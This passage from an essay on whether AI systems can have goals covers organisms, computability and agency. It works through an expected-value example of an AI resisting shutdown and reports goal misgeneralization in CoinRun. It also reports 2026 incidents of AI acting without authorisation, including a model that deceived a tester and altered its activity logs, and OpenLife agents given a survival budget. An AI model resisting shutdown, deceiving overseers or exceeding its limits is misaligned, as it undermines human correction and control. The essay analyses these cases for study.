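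Hofmeyr also described what he called the *starting problem*. None of the three processes can run until the other two are running, so nobody could start a cell by switching them on one at a time. Jaeger and colleagues see this as the difference between a living cell and a program with feedback, because the processes in a program affect each other but don't build each other as they do in a cell.

### The dispute over computability

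Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho argued in 2006 that Rosen's proof was wrong and that several of its central notions were badly defined. Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen's, replied in 2007 that Chu and Ho had used the wrong definition of a mechanism, so their criticism did not apply to the proof.

In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart wrote closure to efficient causation as an expression in the *λ-calculus*, a mathematical language in which a function can take other functions, and even itself, as inputs. The λ-calculus is also one of the standard definitions of what a computer can compute. They concluded that a computer could in principle simulate this kind of closure, although life might involve more than closure.

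Jaeger had conceded much of this in his 2023 paper. He noted that self-producing patterns have long existed in cellular automata, grids of squares that change according to simple rules. He also accepted that programs able to rewrite their own rules can capture the circular pattern of closure. But he did not think such a simulation would show everything a living system can do, citing Rosen, Louie and Hofmeyr.

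In a footnote to their 2024 paper, Jaeger and colleagues answer Mossio, Longo and Stewart. They say that the λ-calculus version only reproduces symbols that refer to each other, whereas the original problem concerns physical parts that construct each other. They also agree that Rosen's claim about computability "seems to be missing the point", and write that "computability is not the issue, but formalizability is". They mean that nobody can state in advance everything a living system might do.

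That is a considerable concession, because if a computer can reproduce the circular pattern, Rosen's theorem no longer separates organisms from algorithms. The argument then depends on the claim that life can't be fully formalised. The paper's main support for that claim is the regress about relevance, which applies to bacteria as much as to networks. In the 2026 interview, Brain Inspired's guest defended the claim partly by saying that "No model is perfect", which is also true of models of storms. His more specific reason was that an organism can always do something its modeller left out. That is a good reason to expect biologists' models to stay incomplete, but it has no obvious connection with goals.

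An online reviewer of *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper considers only the kind of computation that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer, can do. The reviewer proposes that life is "hypercomputational", meaning that it does a kind of computation beyond Turing machines. The proposal changes little for today's AI systems, because they run on ordinary computers.

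### Simulating an organism and having a goal

Even if Rosen was right, it wouldn't follow that algorithms can't have goals. Whether a computer can fully simulate a system and whether that system has goals of its own are different questions.

Machines can be hard to simulate as well. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands describe an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to design robot controllers directly on a chip. The search varied the size of the transistors and how they were connected, and kept the designs that steered the robot best. The resulting circuits relied so heavily on the chip's physical quirks that they worked noticeably worse when the researchers moved them to a different part of it. Attempts to write an equivalent algorithm failed to reproduce the behaviour, though this doesn't prove that no algorithm could. Even if none could, steering the robot would still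 be a derived goal, because the researchers chose the task.

Even if biologists wrote a program that predicted everything a bacterium does, the bacterium would be no less precarious, so on the theory of self-production it would still have the goal of staying alive. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands make a related point about James Watt's governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. An engineer can describe the governor with a computation, but that doesn't make it a computer. Likewise, a computation might be able to describe organisms even if they aren't computers.

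Jaeger could make a simpler argument that doesn't need Rosen's theorem or the regress. The philosopher John Searle observed that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use this distinction between simulating a process and carrying it out to argue that computation alone cannot produce consciousness. The distinction applies at least as well to self-production. When a simulated cell repairs its simulated membrane, it doesn't repair the computer, and the computer doesn't depend on the repair. If intrinsic goals require physical self-production, as this argument must assume, then such a simulation lacks them however accurate it is.

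### How the claims about capability have fared

Jaeger wrote in 2023 that algorithms outperform people at many well-defined tasks, including intricate proofs with many steps. His view is therefore consistent with the mathematics of 2026, including the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow that OpenAI's agents found in September. These results are harder to reconcile with the view of Roli and colleagues, who used mathematical discovery as an example of thinking that goes beyond algorithms and wrote that a mathematician's "insight itself is not algorithmic". Either these proofs needed no insight, or algorithms can achieve what they thought required it. Jaeger also said that algorithms can't compete with people at tasks that require common sense, changes of perspective or handling ill-defined problems. Long software projects test that claim more directly. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting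 Bun in Rust* (2026), describes how AI agents translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. But translation is a fairly well-defined task, because the old program shows what the new one should do. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. That is roughly the division Jaeger expected. But systems are easier to train when their answers can be checked, so the gap may reflect current training methods rather than a permanent limit on algorithms.

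## What the argument implies for AI systems that pursue goals

Jaeger argues that an algorithm, unlike an organism, gets its goals from outside and can affect the world only through people or equipment that people supply. He infers that an "unaligned autonomous AGI" running free of its computing environment is "extremely unlikely". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most kinds of thinking, and it would be unaligned if its goals conflicted with theirs. Jaeger still thinks AI can do harm, and he wants regulators to deal with deceptive and dangerous uses of today's tools rather than worry about a future superintelligence.

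The point about equipment is weak, because a system can act through equipment it didn't make. A program can send an email without having built the network, and a robot arm moves the same way whoever made it. AI agents now browse the web, run code and make payments.

The remaining point, about goals, supports the conclusion only if a system needs intrinsic goals to pursue a goal dangerously. Jaeger doesn't argue that it does, though he says that algorithms always act on somebody's behalf. But an algorithm can act on somebody's behalf without staying under their control. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. The program had no goal of its own, but a design mistake made it copy itself far more often than Morris intended. Thousands of machines slowed down or stopped, and he couldn't regain control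 of the program.

Jaeger repeated his view in 2026 to the podcaster Matthew Sheffield, in *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*. He said that AI has no will or motivation, and that the danger lies in people handing their agency to a machine that has none. He allowed that someone could create a real artificial agent, probably in a biology laboratory, and predicted that this would be "a disaster". So he seems to think that a machine becomes dangerous in its own right only when it has intrinsic goals.

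The biologists Soto and Sonnenschein make a similar point about responsibility in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025). They hold that a machine that seems to act as an agent only reflects the agency of its makers, and that any harm it does is "totally attributable" to the people who design and use it. They may be right about blame, but knowing who is to blame doesn't help anyone predict what a machine will do, just as an owner's responsibility for a dog bite doesn't help predict whether the dog will bite. Soto and Sonnenschein also want governments to regulate AI whether or not machines ever become agents.

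### Resisting shutdown without valuing survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that almost any goal gives a capable system the same instrumental goals: to keep running, gather resources and stop people from changing its goal.

Suppose that finishing a task is worth 1 to a system and nothing else is worth anything. If the system keeps running, it finishes with probability 0.9. There is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down first, and it can remove that chance at a cost of 0.05. The expected values of its two options are:

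- Avoid shutdown: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85
- Accept the risk: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The system does better by avoiding shutdown, even though it places no value on survival. This is worthwhile whenever the loss from avoiding shutdown is smaller than the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success. That product is 0.18 here. If the chance of shutdown were only 5%, it would be 0.045, and the system would do better to leave the switch alone.

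The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The system chooses the option with the higher expected value.
- It knows about the possible shutdown and has a way to prevent it.
- It gets nothing if it stops early, and no credit for letting people stop it.
- The cost of 0.05 covers everything it loses by resisting, including any penalty if someone catches it.

Changing an assumption can reverse the result. If the system also scored 0.9 for letting someone shut it down, accepting the risk would be worth 0.9 in total, which beats 0.85. The hard part is training a system to really have that goal. The example shows only that an incentive exists. Language models don't normally calculate expected values before they act, so researchers have to test whether a given model responds to the incentive.

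The biological argument does undercut a different argument, that an advanced AI will want to survive because every organism does. According to the theory of self-production, organisms have that goal because they are precarious. Since a program isn't precarious, the fact that organisms want to survive is no reason to expect that a program will. Accordingly, the system in the example has no reason to keep running once it finishes the task. If an identical copy would take over after a shutdown, accepting the risk of shutdown would be worth 0.9, and resisting would be no better.

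The difference from organisms isn't entirely reassuring, though. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that natural selection favoured cooperative capacities and emotions in people. AI agents don't inherit these traits and would have to acquire something like them from training.

### Where a goal came from and whether it is the right one

A derived goal may differ from the one the designers meant to supply. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with the video game CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the trained agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully.

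During training, nobody could have told from the agent's behaviour whether its goal was the coin or the end of the level, because the coin was at the end of the level. Moving the coin separated the two goals, much as Walsh's what-if test would. The goal of reaching the end came from training, so it was derived, but it wasn't the one the designers wanted.

Who can revoke a goal is a separate matter again, as these cases show:

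| Goal | Where it came from | Did the designer mean it? | Who can revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium's goal of staying alive | Its own organisation | It has no designer | Nobody, short of killing it |
| The CoinRun agent's goal of reaching the right-hand end | Training | No | The researchers, by retraining it or switching it off |
| A coding agent's goal of fixing a fault for a user | The user | Usually | The user |
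| The 1988 program's goal of copying itself | Its programmer | Yes, but not so often | Not its programmer, once it had spread |

Jaeger's argument concerns the second column. The risk that an AI system will do harm on its own depends mostly on the last two columns and on how capable the system is.

### What misbehaviour shows about goals

By 2026, AI systems far more capable than a game-playing agent had also shown unwanted behaviour. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July 2026, in which AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions outside their test environments. These systems exceeded their limits even though none of them had an intrinsic goal by Jaeger's criteria.

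A system's goal is harder to identify from such incidents. An agent that breaks the rules of a test may be pursuing a high score instead of the task, as the CoinRun agent pursued the end of the level instead of the coin. It may instead have misread the instructions. Fourie accepts that the incidents are not direct evidence of instrumental goals.

Fourie gives more weight to a case from the UK's AI Security Institute. During a security test, a model invented several identities, tried to talk a person into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals. That seems fair, because the deception served the task, but we can't tell from one episode how the model would have behaved if deception had not helped.

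Repeated tests could show more about why a model resists shutdown. If it resists only to finish a task, it should stop resisting when the task is complete or when a copy can take over. If it values running for its own sake, it should resist in those cases too. It may instead be imitating characters who fear death in the stories it learned from, in which case its resistance should depend on how dramatically the researchers describe the situation. But even if a model always resisted, that wouldn't give it an intrinsic goal in Jaeger's sense, which depends on whether the system makes and repairs itself.

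Regulators may not need to settle whether AI systems have goals of their own. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring how rigid an agent's preferences are, how far it operates without supervision, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. None of these measures depends on where the goal came from. Boddy and Joseph would take these measurements from the model's internal activity, since an agent might disguise its outputs, and let regulators cap the measured properties for sensitive uses. They haven't yet tested the method.

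### Is an AI system an agent?

Recent authors disagree on this question, partly because they want the word "agent" for different purposes. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran helped to formulate in 2009. They conclude that a language model, which they call a "library-that-talks", clearly fails two of them. It isn't an individual, since its activity neither produces nor maintains it, and it is hard even to say whether "it" is the text being processed, the model or the hardware. It also doesn't generate its own norms. It only partly fails the third condition, which is being the source of its interactions.

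Although Barandiaran and Almendros share much of Jaeger's theory, they don't find this reassuring. They complain that people who dismiss language models as simple statistical machines tend to blame the risks on hype, and so overlook what the systems can do. They also warn that small errors can accumulate catastrophically when no person is correcting an AI agent.

Chai and Railton define agency by what a system can do. They list seven capacities, including representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, planning, learning from results and working without outside control. A system can have each to a greater or lesser degree. They count even a robot vacuum cleaner as a very limited agent if it learns the layout of a room and decides when to clean. People still specify most AI agents' final goals, but Chai and Railton don't think a system has to choose its own final goals to be an agent. They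 are more concerned about the smaller goals that an agent forms along the way, such as preventing people from turning it off.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by whether they are under a *mandate*, an authorisation to act on someone's behalf that this person can revoke. An agent under a mandate is delegated, and one without a mandate is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside. A coding agent working for a developer is therefore delegated, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

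This moves attention from a goal's history to who has authority now, which is more useful for assigning responsibility. But a mandate is a right, and someone can have the right to stop an agent without being able to. Ferreira acknowledges this by treating the power to shut an agent down separately, as belonging to its owner. An agent that ignored its user's attempts to revoke its authority might keep acting without being entitled to.

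Fourie asks what kind of agent an AI system might be. He identifies eight types of agency by combining three distinctions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Few lawyers object to classifying a corporation as a collective, legal, non-human agent. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system qualifies as a moral agent, but he suggests that the law might one day treat some systems as individual legal agents. This would add to the responsibility of developers and owners rather than replace it.

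Corporations show that legal agency doesn't require a living body or intentions like a person's. Fourie extends legal agency to AI because investigators can't always trace a system's actions to a particular human decision. This reasoning contradicts Soto and Sonnenschein's claim that people are responsible for all of the harm. However, the difficulty of finding the right person to blame doesn't show that the machine should be blamed, and Fourie leaves open how anyone would hold it to account.

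### OpenLife: agents that have to pay their way

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to give AI agents something like an organism's need to keep itself going. In *OpenLife*, they ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June. Five used commercial language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the sixth used a smaller model on a local computer. Each use of the model drew on a budget, and the researchers counted running out of money as death. The agents had no assigned task, but they could publish work, talk to people and each other, and try to earn money.

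Each agent also kept a memory and a set of files describing who it was and how it should act. The language model retained nothing between sessions, so it read these files whenever it woke up, and the agent could rewrite them for next time. Early on, one agent used most of its daily budget waking every five minutes and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose the name sami and began its self-description with a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

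The agents were active, but none earned enough to supplement its $600 starting balance and survive, so from 9 May the researchers provided an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any agent earned was $5, when a stranger bought a book of sami's essays. Websites that require phone numbers or proof of being human were part of the problem. But Masumori and colleagues also found that models good at solving the problems they are given were much worse at finding and solving the problems that mattered for their own survival. That fits Jaeger's claim that algorithms have trouble with ill-defined problems, though the sample was only six agents, built on early designs.

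It is less clear whether the agents developed any interest in surviving. The software originally included a rule against pursuing self-preservation. In late April the researchers removed this rule and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues admit that they can't separate spontaneous change from the effect of the new description. An agent may simply act as if it is alive because the description says so.

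They also say that they have achieved neither closure nor autopoiesis. The memory and the instruction files come closest. An agent's memory shapes the instructions it writes for itself, and those instructions shape what it does and so what enters its memory. Each helps to produce the other, which resembles closure of constraints, with the language model and the computers as part of the environment. But a cell's parts wear out, and the cell must keep replacing them. If an OpenLife agent stops, its files stay as they are and someone can restart it months later, so the loop changes the files but isn't what keeps them in existence.

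The budget makes continued operation depend on what the agent does, but only because the researchers decided that an empty account means death, and they changed that rule when the money ran out. A zookeeper can also rescue an animal whose hunger is real, but only by supplying the food its body needs to rebuild itself, not by changing a rule. The agents' need for money is real in one respect, since somebody has to pay for the computing. But their earnings don't repair the computers or rebuild the model, and people outside the system do both. Staying solvent is therefore closer to another assigned task than to self-production, even though the agents had to work out for themselves how to do it.
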